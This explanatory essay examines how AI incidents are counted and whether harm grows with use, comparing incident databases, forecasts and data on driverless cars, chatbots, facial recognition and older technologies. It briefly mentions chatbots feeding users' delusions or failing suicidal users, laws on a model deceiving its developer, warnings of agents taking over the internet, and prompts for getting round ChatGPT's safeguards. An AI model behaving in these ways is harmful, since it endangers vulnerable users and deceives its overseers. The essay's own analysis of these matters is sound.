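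3. It passes on the events whose tags concern AI.

The monitor's software then labels each event an incident if an AI system led to harm, or a hazard if harm plausibly could follow. It also writes a summary and a justification for each label.

This broader method finds about ten times as many cases. According to Stanford HAI, the monitor recorded a record-high 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months, while the AI Incident Database averaged 30 a month in 2025. Stanford HAI prefers the human-edited database for its main series because the database's records are more stable, but notes that it adds cases slowly and overrepresents English-language media and prominent events.

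The monitor's totals also depend heavily on which labels are included. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) used its data to forecast the workload of AI regulators. The paper's series averages about 20 events a month in 2018, passes 500 by late 2023 and peaks at 844 in early 2024. That series combines incidents and hazards, whereas Stanford HAI's count of 435 for January 2026 includes only incidents, so the lower figure does not show that AI harm halved in two years.

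Some of the hazards counted by the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* are only warnings about AI, so this part of the count rises as people warn more. Eight of the monitor's 17 newest entries in mid-September 2026 were hazards. They included a warning by China's minister of state security, an appeal by the UN's human rights chief, and a television interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet.

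The other nine entries were incidents, but none described a machine injuring somebody by accident. Two involved military drones that worked as their operators intended. Others involved faked videos of politicians and influencers, a trade in facial data, and researchers who showed that AI tools could match Georgia's voters to their ballots. Seventeen entries are a tiny sample, but they illustrate how few entries in such a total may concern the factory robots and driverless cars of the original argument.

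### What one entry stands for

Counting incidents requires a rule for where one ends and the next begins. One of the September entries covers 12 websites that New York authorities shut down for distributing fake pornography of about 1,200 people. The monitor counts this as one incident, but 12 or 1,200 would be just as defensible. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's unsolved questions. Nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, or how to count harm that a single model spreads over many people.

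The rule for what counts as one incident affects the growth rate as well as the total. Suppose a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to 10 people in one year and to 1,000 in the next. If editors treat it as one continuing failure, the count stays at one while harm grows a hundredfold. If they open an entry for every victim who appears in the news, the count depends on how much journalists cover the story.

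Automatic grouping also sometimes splits one event into several entries or merges separate events into one. On 12 September 2026 the monitor had one entry for AI leaders calling for slower development and another for Anthropic and OpenAI agreeing to slow down. Both described the same exchange between Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Two days later a single entry combined breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems with general warnings about cyberattacks. Splitting raises the total and merging lowers it, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

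The monitor can also date an incident later than the harm involved. Another entry dated September 2026, labeled an incident, records that Iowa would distribute $126 million from a settlement with Meta over harm to children's mental health. The alleged harm happened before the settlement. A wave of lawsuits could therefore raise the count years after the underlying harm had peaked.

Editors at the AI Incident Database avoid some of these errors by reading the articles, but they keep adding incidents to past years' totals, and they have had the least time to do this for the newest year. Another 36 incidents for 2025 would raise its total to 398 and the ratio of 2025 incidents to 2024 incidents from 1.55 to 1.71. If the 36 were added to 2024 instead, the ratio would fall to 1.35.

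Reporting delays vary with the type of incident. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found a mean delay of 170 days for incidents with self-driving vehicles. For deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, the median delay since 2021 was one day. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a few very late reports can raise a mean. Still, a count taken soon after the end of a year is probably more complete for deepfakes than for self-driving vehicles, which makes deepfakes, the newer type, look like a larger share of incidents than they were.

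### Harm that never reaches a database

An event enters the AI Incident Database only if a journalist or researcher writes about it and somebody then submits the report. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that all the world's reporting covers only a fraction of the harm people experience. He also attributed part of the rise in recorded incidents to closer media scrutiny of AI. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the series, warns that undercounting is especially likely in regions with less media coverage.

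An undercount distorts the trend only if the share of incidents that are reported changes. If that share rose by 25% a year, recorded growth of 56% a year would mean that actual incidents grew by only 25% a year, doubling in about three years instead of 1.6.

The share could also fall if news outlets stop covering incidents that have become common, such as scams with cloned voices. The database would then understate growth. Atherton worries that people will stop paying attention to present harms. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger across all types of incident, so the size and direction of the bias are unknown.

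News coverage of AI incidents can increase the number recorded. In early 2026 Atherton wrote in a blog post for the database that fraud using deepfakes had become a default business model. Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Such coverage encourages journalists to look for more cases, and the cases they find go into the database.

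The OECD tries to allow for changing attention by dividing its count of incidents and hazards by the number of all AI events in the news. It says this share has fallen. The count can still rise, though. If the number of AI events in the news triples and the share falls by a quarter, the count rises by a factor of 2.25.

News coverage is a poor measure of AI use, however. A product launch or a stock-market rally adds to the denominator without exposing anyone to an AI system, while a billion uneventful chatbot conversations add nothing. The falling share shows that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects a general rise in AI coverage, but it doesn't show that AI has become safer per use.

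Exposure, meaning how much AI is used, would be a better denominator, but no one has a good measure of it for AI as a whole. As a rough illustration, suppose use grew as fast as the total computing power of Nvidia chips, by a factor of 2.3 a year. Recorded incidents grew by a factor of 1.56 a year, so incidents per unit of use would have fallen by about a third each year (1.56 / 2.3 ≈ 0.68). Much of that computing power trains models instead of serving users, so the calculation shows only that the count can rise steeply while the rate of harm falls.

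New laws will make the counts even harder to compare from year to year. Sidhu and colleagues describe duties to report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act and a narrower category, "critical safety incidents", under laws in California and New York. The EU's definition covers harm that has occurred, including deaths and serious damage to health. California's also includes cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. If such reports become public, the recorded number could jump even if the technology had not changed. The reports would also leave out the lesser harms that make up much of today's databases.

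### Which incidents are rising

A single growth factor for all incidents hides large differences between types. A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology uses a language model to sort incidents in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of harm and severity, based on the news reports behind each entry. Using this classification, Booth found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of harmful interactions between people and computers rose, including cases where conversations with a chatbot fed a user's delusions.

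Reports of malicious use grew the most, by a factor of eight between 2022 and 2025, or doubling every year on average. The total rose by a factor of about 3.5. If a fifth of the roughly 104 incidents in 2022 were malicious, those 21 incidents would have become 166 by 2025, and the others would have grown from 83 to 196, or by a factor of 1.33 a year. The starting share is a guess, but for any plausible value, accidents and other unintended harms grew more slowly than the total.

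The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* supports this reading. The share of incidents that people caused on purpose has risen every year since 2021, while the share due to a system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of the reports. Before 2023, according to Booth, self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems reported most often. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined.

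A falling share does not necessarily mean fewer failures. If failures of capability had dropped from 40% of incidents in 2023 to 25% in 2025, for example, their number would still have risen from 60 to about 90. But that increase could not explain most of the growth in total incidents. Incidents in which harm results from a machine doing its job badly, the category closest to the third premise, have become a smaller part of the record as the total has risen sharply.

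The language model's classifications haven't yet been fully validated, and the model can't use details that news reports leave out. In scams, for example, journalists often know which social network carried a fake advertisement but not which program made it. More than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Still, sorting errors alone are unlikely to explain a shift as large as a doubling of malicious use every year.

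The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, some come and go, and some decline. The shares add up to 100%, so one theme's share can fall simply because another has attracted more coverage.

### News reports against mandatory ones

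Self-driving vehicle testing is one field in which researchers can compare news-based counts with records that companies must file by law. California requires every company that tests these vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues treated the collision reports as the best available approximation to the truth and asked whether an analyst using the AI Incident Database would have reached the same conclusions.

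They report comparing the two series month by month over 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The database had zero to four incidents a month, and California had up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Either series therefore accounts for only about 1.5% (0.123 squared) of the variation in the other.

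Slow reporting does not explain the mismatch. When Abraham and colleagues shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the highest correlation was 0.199, at a lag of two months, and it was still not statistically significant.

Public health agencies often cannot count cases exactly, so they judge what phase an epidemic is in. Abraham and colleagues also tested this coarser approach on AI incidents. They defined six phases, including rapid expansion, a persistently high level without effective controls, and rare occurrence under control. They then applied the same rules to both series and checked how often the phases agreed.

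The answer was 15.3% of months. Because some phases are more common than others, two unrelated series would agree in 9.7% of months by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the two series fill:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The database recorded no incidents in 54% of the months, even though California's records had at least one collision in every month.

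The news-based incident database also failed to show most of the sudden shifts in California's collision data. A standard algorithm for detecting breaks in a series found five in the collision data and three in the database, and only two matched. The unmatched breaks in the collision data were in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023. Abraham and colleagues think they probably reflect the pandemic's effect on testing and the suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise.

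The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the database, for two reasons. First, the series don't cover the same events. California's reports cover only test vehicles in that state and include minor bumps, whereas the database includes incidents elsewhere and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. Second, the news-based counts are too small to expect a high monthly correlation. If journalists picked up a fixed share of collisions at random, averaging 0.6 incidents a month, and monthly collisions typically varied by 60% around their own average, chance alone would limit the expected correlation to about 0.4.

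A correlation of 0.123 is well below even that. The yearly total for all AI incidents could still be right, because adding up 12 months and many technologies averages out some of the noise. But self-driving car crashes should be relatively easy to count from news reports, because a few well-known companies operate the cars on public streets, and a crash has witnesses and often a police report. If news coverage tracks these crashes so poorly, there is little reason to trust it for hiring software or medical advice, where victims may not know that AI was involved.

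Another advantage of mandatory records is that they include mileage, so analysts can calculate collisions per mile. Abraham and colleagues warn that without such a denominator, incident reports are likely to make people think AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common.

They found the database useful when they read the articles instead of counting them. They identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after a crash in October 2023. They already knew the industry's history, which made these easier to spot, so this wasn't a blind test. Still, a case file can show what went wrong and who could have prevented it, even if the collection isn't a representative sample.

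### Two forecasts to 2030

Forecasters have nevertheless extended these counts into the future. Cebrian and colleagues took the OECD monitor's monthly figures from January 2018 to October 2024 and projected them to 2030 in three scenarios:

- more than 2,500 incidents and hazards a month if AI adoption goes unchecked
- about 1,000 a month with moderate regulation
- fewer than today after a decline from 2025 under strong regulation

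Their method is exponential smoothing, and despite its name it doesn't assume exponential growth. It estimates the current level of a series from a weighted average in which older observations count for less and less:

new level = a × latest count + (1 − a) × previous level

The weights shrink exponentially for older months. With a = 0.3, the latest month has a weight of 30%, the month before 21% and the one before that about 15%. The trend that the forecaster adds to this level determines whether the forecast rises, falls or stays flat.

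The projected growth is slower than the scenario labels suggest. Monthly events would have to grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year to rise from 500 in late 2023 to 2,500 in 2030, and by about 1.1 a year to reach 1,000. Even the worst case is slower than the recent growth of the AI Incident Database.

The link between the scenarios and regulation is also weak. Smoothing past counts can produce a high, a middle and a low path, but it can't show which laws would lead to which path. Cebrian and colleagues support the link by citing a June 2023 ChatGPT update, after which the number of new prompts for getting around its safeguards fell. This shows that a company can make one kind of misuse harder, but it provides little evidence of how legislation would affect all AI incidents worldwide.

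Later data allow a rough check of the worst case. In mid-September 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards. Even if all of them had happened since January 2024, the average would be about 540 a month. The worst case, a steady climb from 500 a month towards 2,500, would have averaged about 710 over the same period. The monitor's current data therefore don't support it, and the monthly average for incidents and hazards combined has hardly grown beyond the level Cebrian and colleagues reported for late 2023.

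AI incidents may still be rising. Stanford HAI describes a sharp increase in the same monitor's count of incidents, excluding hazards, up to the record of January 2026. The OECD may also have removed duplicates or changed its filters since Cebrian and colleagues downloaded their data, in which case the old and new totals aren't comparable. Forecasts of an automatic news monitor's counts depend partly on how its operators will run it.

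The other forecast, published in January 2026, applies Poisson regression to the AI Incident Database and projects 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. Poisson regression is a standard method for counts of rare events, and in its basic form it assumes

ln(expected incidents) = a + b × year

Each year multiplies the expected count by eᵇ, so exponential growth is built into the equation. The forecasters let the growth rate change in 2021, when incidents began to rise faster, and gave recent years extra weight. They also scaled up the incomplete total for 2025 based on how reports were spread over earlier years. They got their range of 6 to 11 by running the model many times with slightly different assumptions.

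If 2025 is the starting point, a rise of 6 to 11 times in five years means growth by a factor of 1.43 to 1.62 a year. The actual annual factor for the past two years, 1.56, is within that range and would give a ninefold rise if it continued. The forecast is therefore close to an extrapolation of recent growth, and it depends on that growth continuing. The forecasters acknowledge that incidents would level off once AI reached full adoption, but their model leaves out both this effect and that of any new policy.

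The forecasters tested the method by predicting 2022 to 2024 using only data from earlier years. It didn't always beat a simple rule that carries the recent average forward, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. They then used the errors from this test to tune the model's uncertainty range, so they can't also use the same years to check that the range is reliable. Poisson regression also assumes that incidents occur independently, but one popular app or widely covered scandal can produce a cluster of them. The forecasters also note that a single person compiled half of the reports, so a change in that person's habits could change the total for reasons unrelated to AI.

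The 362 incidents of 2025 are consistent with the model, but the model was fitted to most of that year's data. For 2026, the model implies roughly 520 to 590 incidents. The quadratic curve from the start of this section gives 536, so a count in that range would fit both curves equally well. The straight line gives 491, close enough that late additions to the database could raise the count from one forecast to another.

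## When automated systems are used more, does harm rise in proportion?

Yearly incident totals don't account for how much people use AI, so they can't show whether harm keeps pace with capability. Whether it does depends on how closely use follows capability and how closely harm follows use.

### From capability to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the use of AI lags far behind its capability. They divide the path from a new method to its effects into four stages: researchers invent the method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations slowly change how they work. AI can help or hurt people only once somebody uses it, so a sudden jump in capability need not cause a sudden jump in harm.

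Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the lag between developing AI methods and using them is longest where mistakes can do serious harm. They compiled about 50 systems that predict how individuals will behave, such as tools for estimating criminal risk, and found that most rely on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods are harder to check. A sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was relying in part on doctors having already suspected the condition.

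Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours. Both improved through practice, but the cars practised on streets with people in them, so their developers could expand testing only slowly.

Current figures support this argument for businesses. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of US firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that weighting firms by number of employees raises the share from 18% to 32%, because large firms use AI more.

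The growth rates below come from several surveys. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) gives the increase for firms up to September 2025, and TechInformed reports the most recent share. The figures for individuals come from the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿* (2026), lists the user numbers OpenAI has disclosed.

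| Measure of use | Change | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, year to September 2025 | up 68% | 1.7 |
| US firms, end of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 18% to 21% | about 1.4 |
| US workers using generative AI for work, August 2024 to November 2025 | 33% to 41% | 1.2 |
| US adults using it outside work, same period | 36% to 50% | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT weekly users, October 2024 to October 2025 | 250 million to 800 million | 3.2 |
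| ChatGPT weekly users, October 2025 to autumn 2026 | 800 million to 1.2 billion | 1.5 |

The two rows for firms are separate because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and it now asks whether they use it in any business function. Poleg warns against reading the resulting jump as growth in adoption.

Even before the change, the estimate of AI use depended on how the responses were weighted. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the same survey to estimate that the employment-weighted share had recently fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with sharp declines at the largest businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of alumni of a Goldman Sachs programme, who are not typical business owners. Of these, 86% used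 AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

ChatGPT is harder to fit into the argument. Its user numbers more than tripled in a year, close to METR's long-run yearly growth factor of 3.6 for the time horizon. Growth has since slowed, and PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that it neared a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected. Weekly user numbers understate growth in use if each person has longer conversations or hands over more tasks than before.

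Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion". They argue that diffusion depends on how long people use a product and what they use it for. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to these measures and argues that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones.

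Working hours are a sensible measure for productivity but a poor one for some harms. A hospital must change its procedures before it can use an AI system that could misdiagnose patients, while a lonely teenager can start confiding in a chatbot right away. The lag that Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore slows the growth of exposure much more in factories and hospitals than in private conversation.

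### Estimating harm and exposure separately

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compare two periods when the data are poor. The analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period, then estimates harm and exposure separately for each period.

An authoritative record, such as mandatory crash reports, is the best source. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the method is to give no estimate. Incident databases serve mainly as a lower bound because they miss so many incidents.

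The trends in exposure and in the harm rate determine the classification.

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

"Mitigating" does not mean that total harm is falling, since exposure can grow faster than the harm rate falls.

Mengesha and colleagues also calculate how confident one can be in a classification. The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor, u, and they assume a 95% chance that the true value lies between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. A computer draws many random values from these ranges and classifies each draw. If the direction of a trend differs between draws, they move part of the weight to a fifth category, "unclassifiable". The uncertainty factors are judgements, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

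### Driverless vehicles

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of impact. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 such crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Most involved only property damage. Some crashes may be counted twice because more than one company reported them.

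Nobody publishes the matching mileage, so they pieced it together:

1. An industry association estimated the total distance that US autonomous vehicles had ever driven at 44 million miles by about June 2023, 70 million by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. Interpolation gives about 57 million miles for 2024 alone.
2. Waymo, the largest operator, announced 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, which puts it at about 170 million in December 2025.
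3. Waymo accounted for 49% of the association's miles and 68% of the crash reports. Averaging the two shares gives about 300 million miles for the whole industry by the end of 2025, of which about 187 million fell in that year.

Crashes grew by a factor of 1.9 and miles by a factor of about 3.3, so the harm rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. With uncertainty factors of 1.1 for crashes and 1.5 for miles, the method gives a probability of 91% for "mitigating", 2.1% for "escalating" and 6.9% for "unclassifiable".

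The weakest part of this calculation is Waymo's share of the miles. Using its share of crashes as a stand-in assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as everybody else, which a safety analyst would want to check. Recalculating with each share alone shows how much the result depends on it.

| Waymo's assumed share | Industry miles in 2025 | Crashes per million miles in 2025 | Elasticity of harm |
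|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 234 million | 4.4 | 0.45 |
| Average of both | 187 million | 5.4 | 0.54 |
| 68% | 137 million | 7.5 | 0.73 |

The crash rate falls in every row, so it seems fairly safe to say that the rate fell, but not by how much. Part of the fall may come from reporting, since in June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of crashes with only minor damage.

California's records cover a longer period. Abraham and colleagues divided recorded incidents by the miles that companies reported to the state from December 2020 to November 2024. The number of incidents hardly changed, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the whole period. The p-value was 0.274, so chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. They conclude that the incident counts were driven by growing deployment rather than growing danger. The estimate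 lends some support to this conclusion but is too noisy to establish it.

### Chatbots and suicidal users

The other measurable case concerns US users who ask a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, whether or not an injury follows.

News reports are of little use here. In the AI Incident Database, a language model found two matching cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that summarise large numbers of conversations, one of them about a statement by OpenAI itself. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimated the number of conversations from other sources:

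- ChatGPT's weekly users, of whom about 18% are in the US, scaled up by OpenAI's share of chatbot traffic, give 34 million US chatbot users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
- OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
- OpenAI's tests imply that its default model gave undesired responses in about 60% of difficult conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

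Multiplying these gives the number of harmful conversations. By this estimate, exposure rose from 4 million conversations in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of about 1.7, so the share of conversations with a harmful response fell from 60% to 33%. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, "mitigating" gets 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

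The large "unclassifiable" share comes from the penalty for uncertain direction. Without that penalty, the same inputs give about an 82% chance that the harm rate fell and a 14% chance that it rose.

The absolute numbers are not very reliable. OpenAI tested its models on unusually challenging conversations, so 60% probably overstates how often they failed in ordinary ones. The calculation also applies OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, including services like Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and whose characters tend to agree with the user. Many of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers, so the average could improve while the most vulnerable group became worse off.

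The comparison between years is more reliable, because a constant error in the number of conversations or the failure rate cancels out. But all the evidence for the improvement comes from one company's measurements of its own product.

### An elasticity of about one half

The elasticity of harm is similar in the two cases:

driverless vehicles: ln 1.9 / ln 3.3 ≈ 0.54

chatbots: ln 1.7 / ln 3 ≈ 0.48

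Harm rose more slowly than use, by about 0.5% for each 1% increase in use. Both systems therefore caused more total harm in 2025 than in 2024, but less harm per use.

The elasticity of one half comes from two year-over-year comparisons whose agreement may be a coincidence, so it shouldn't be treated as a law. The chatbot figure in particular depends on where the periods begin and end. In January 2024, 34 million weekly users and a 60% failure rate imply about 31,000 harmful conversations a week. In December 2025, 243 million users and an 8% failure rate imply about 29,000. Between those two months, use grew sevenfold and harm stayed roughly level, so the elasticity was about zero.

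From January to July 2025, however, the estimated failure rate didn't change, so harm grew exactly as fast as use, with an elasticity of 1. The failure rate then fell abruptly when OpenAI replaced its default model in August. The annual elasticity of 0.48 averages over both periods. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect changes within a period.

Small differences in elasticity also lead to large differences in crash counts over long stretches of growth. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, more than 17,000 times the driverless mileage of 2025. If driverless miles kept growing 3.3-fold a year, they would reach that total in about eight years. At 5.4 crashes per million miles, that would mean about 18 million reportable crashes a year. An elasticity of 0.54 would give about 200,000, and the other two elasticities in the mileage table would give about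 80,000 and 1.3 million. One year of data isn't enough to forecast crashes over that much growth.

### Wrongful arrests

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in wrongful arrests that US state and local police made because facial recognition software matched the wrong face. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented ten cases through 2024, including two that year. A search of the AI Incident Database found six for 2022 and between 15 and 71 for 2024. Both counts include only arrests that reached a court or a newspaper.

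Exposure is just as hard to establish. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 searches between 2018 and April 2023, but state and local police run most searches, and nobody systematically counts those. Mengesha and colleagues instead used the share of jurisdictions that use the technology. A survey found 20% in 2020, and extending the trend gives 24% for 2022 and 27% for 2024 (plausible range 20% to 41%).

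From 2022 to 2024, the estimated share of jurisdictions grew by an eighth while the database count rose by a factor of between 2.5 and 12, which implies an elasticity of between 8 and 21. Both figures are too weak for that result to mean anything. Police searches with one commercial product doubled between 2023 and 2024 alone, so the share of jurisdictions badly understates growth in use. The true elasticity could be above or below 1. Cases like this are a reason for caution about any conclusion drawn from driverless cars and chatbots, which can be measured partly because regulators and large companies watch them closely.

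### Harm that automation prevents

Total harm from a technology can rise while people become safer, if the technology replaces something worse. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should consider net harm, which subtracts the harm that automation avoids. For driverless cars,

net harm = miles × (crash rate of driverless cars − crash rate of the drivers they replace)

Suppose human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles and driverless cars have one. Over 57 million miles, driverless cars would have 57 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 171, so there would be 114 fewer. Over 187 million miles, driverless cars would have 187 instead of 561, or 374 fewer. A database of AI incidents would show injuries more than tripling, even though the number of crashes avoided had grown by the same proportion.

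Whether automated cars increase or reduce harm overall depends on a fair comparison with human drivers, which Mengesha and colleagues don't make. Researchers at Waymo have published several such comparisons in peer-reviewed journals. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers in the same cities (95% interval 39% to 99%), and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

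These large differences are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average human drivers do in the areas where they operate. The data cover only Waymo, which has an obvious interest in the result. They also provide little evidence about deaths. US drivers have a little more than one death per 100 million miles, so the expected number in 56.7 million miles is below one even for average human drivers.

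Net harm also depends on what the automated trip replaced. A robotaxi ride that replaces a drive home after drinking prevents more harm than the average ride, while one that replaces a train journey probably adds some. Robotaxis also drive miles without a passenger, which adds exposure to crashes that a private car wouldn't have caused.

Nobody has a comparable benchmark for chatbots. In an October 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 35% of US adults under 50 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. Some of them would otherwise have talked to a friend or called a helpline, and some would have talked to nobody. Even with four million harmful conversations, the overall effect could be good or bad, depending on how large these groups are and how much the other eight million conversations helped.

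### Cars, airliners and factory robots

Older machines provide much longer records. In 1949 the British statistician R. J. Smeed compared road deaths in 20 countries and found that they roughly followed the formula

D = 0.0003 × (n × p²)^(1/3)

where D is deaths per year, n the number of vehicles and p the population. With a constant population, the elasticity of deaths with respect to vehicles is one third. A country with 50 million people and 10 million vehicles would have about 8,800 deaths a year. Doubling the number of vehicles would raise that by 26%, to about 11,000, and cut deaths per vehicle by 37%.

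Critics have objected to both the statistics and the word "law". Smeed plotted deaths per vehicle against vehicles per person, so the number of vehicles appears on both axes. Such a plot would slope downwards even if deaths had nothing to do with traffic. The road-safety researcher D. C. Andreassen argued in the 1980s that no single set of exponents fits every country. The formula has also failed in rich countries since then. For Great Britain in 2019, with about 39 million vehicles and 65 million people, it gives about 16,000 deaths, but the actual number was 1,752.

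US government figures on deaths and miles driven avoid the problem with the axes, and they show that the elasticity itself changed.

| Period | Growth in miles driven | Growth in deaths | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–1972 | 23-fold | 4.1-fold | 0.45 |
| 1972–2019 | 2.6-fold | 0.67-fold | −0.43 |

For half a century, American road deaths rose about half as fast as traffic in percentage terms, much like the driverless and chatbot cases. Then deaths fell while traffic kept growing. But the improvement was not automatic. In 2020, Americans drove about 11% less than the year before, and road deaths rose about 7%.

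Commercial aviation improved faster. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimate that a passenger's risk of dying per flight boarded fell worldwide from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 7.9 million in 2008–2017, a factor of about 23. Passenger numbers rose roughly eightfold over the same period, so annual deaths fell by about two thirds and the elasticity was about −0.5. Airliners also became far more automated, but better engines, training, radar and air traffic control contributed too, and these figures can't separate their effects from those of automation.

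*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Larry Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths over those 26 years. The number of industrial robots in US workplaces grew about fivefold in the same period, from around 50,000 to around 260,000. Deaths averaged fewer than two a year, too few to estimate reliably how deaths vary with the number of robots.

These figures rule out harm that grows as fast as computing power. If one worker had died in 1992 and annual deaths had then doubled every two years, the rate Moore's law gives for transistor counts, nearly 20,000 workers in total would have died by 2017.

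Layne's cases also suggest why the number of robots is an imperfect measure of exposure. Most victims were struck by a robot moving under its own power, often during maintenance. Robert Williams's death at Flat Rock fits this pattern. A thousand robots behind locked fences may expose fewer people than ten that workers regularly repair.

### Why harm rates fall, and when they don't

One simple model assumes that the harm rate falls by a fixed percentage each time use doubles, as Wright's law does for production costs:

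harm rate ∝ exposure^(−b)

If the harm rate falls as exposure^(−b), total harm grows as exposure^(1 − b), so its elasticity is 1 − b. With an elasticity of one half, each doubling of exposure cuts the harm rate by 29%. With Smeed's elasticity of one third, the cut is 37%. If b exceeds 1, total harm falls as exposure grows, as it did in aviation.

Engineers have to make the improvements that the formula seems to attribute to use alone. When a system in use crashes or draws a complaint, they can find the cause and change the design. With software, an update can reach every copy at once, whether it fixes a fault or introduces one. Because updates spread so quickly, the chatbot failure rate could drop from 60% to 20% in a month, whereas replacing old cars with ones that have better brakes takes many years.

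Companies also need a reason to act on what they learn. Narayanan and Kapoor note that nineteenth-century steamboat and mining companies put competition ahead of safety because they could leave the consequences to others. Customers and workers usually can't judge how safe a product or workplace is. Inspections, standards and liability make the company bear the consequences, as the verdict against Litton did in the Flat Rock case, so unsafe practices stop being an advantage.

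Narayanan and Kapoor see the same mechanism in self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads the industry in safety, by their account. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that poor safety helped cause these commercial failures. That is plausible for Cruise, which couldn't operate without a licence, but they are generalizing from very few companies, and Tesla, which they also describe as aggressive, is still in business.

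Abraham and colleagues find a similar pattern in the AI Incident Database. Incidents with autonomous vehicles rose sharply after the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the Uber crash of 2018, and returned to their usual level within 6 to 12 months. They attribute the decline to pressure from regulators, courts and public opinion, though fading press attention could have produced the same curve.

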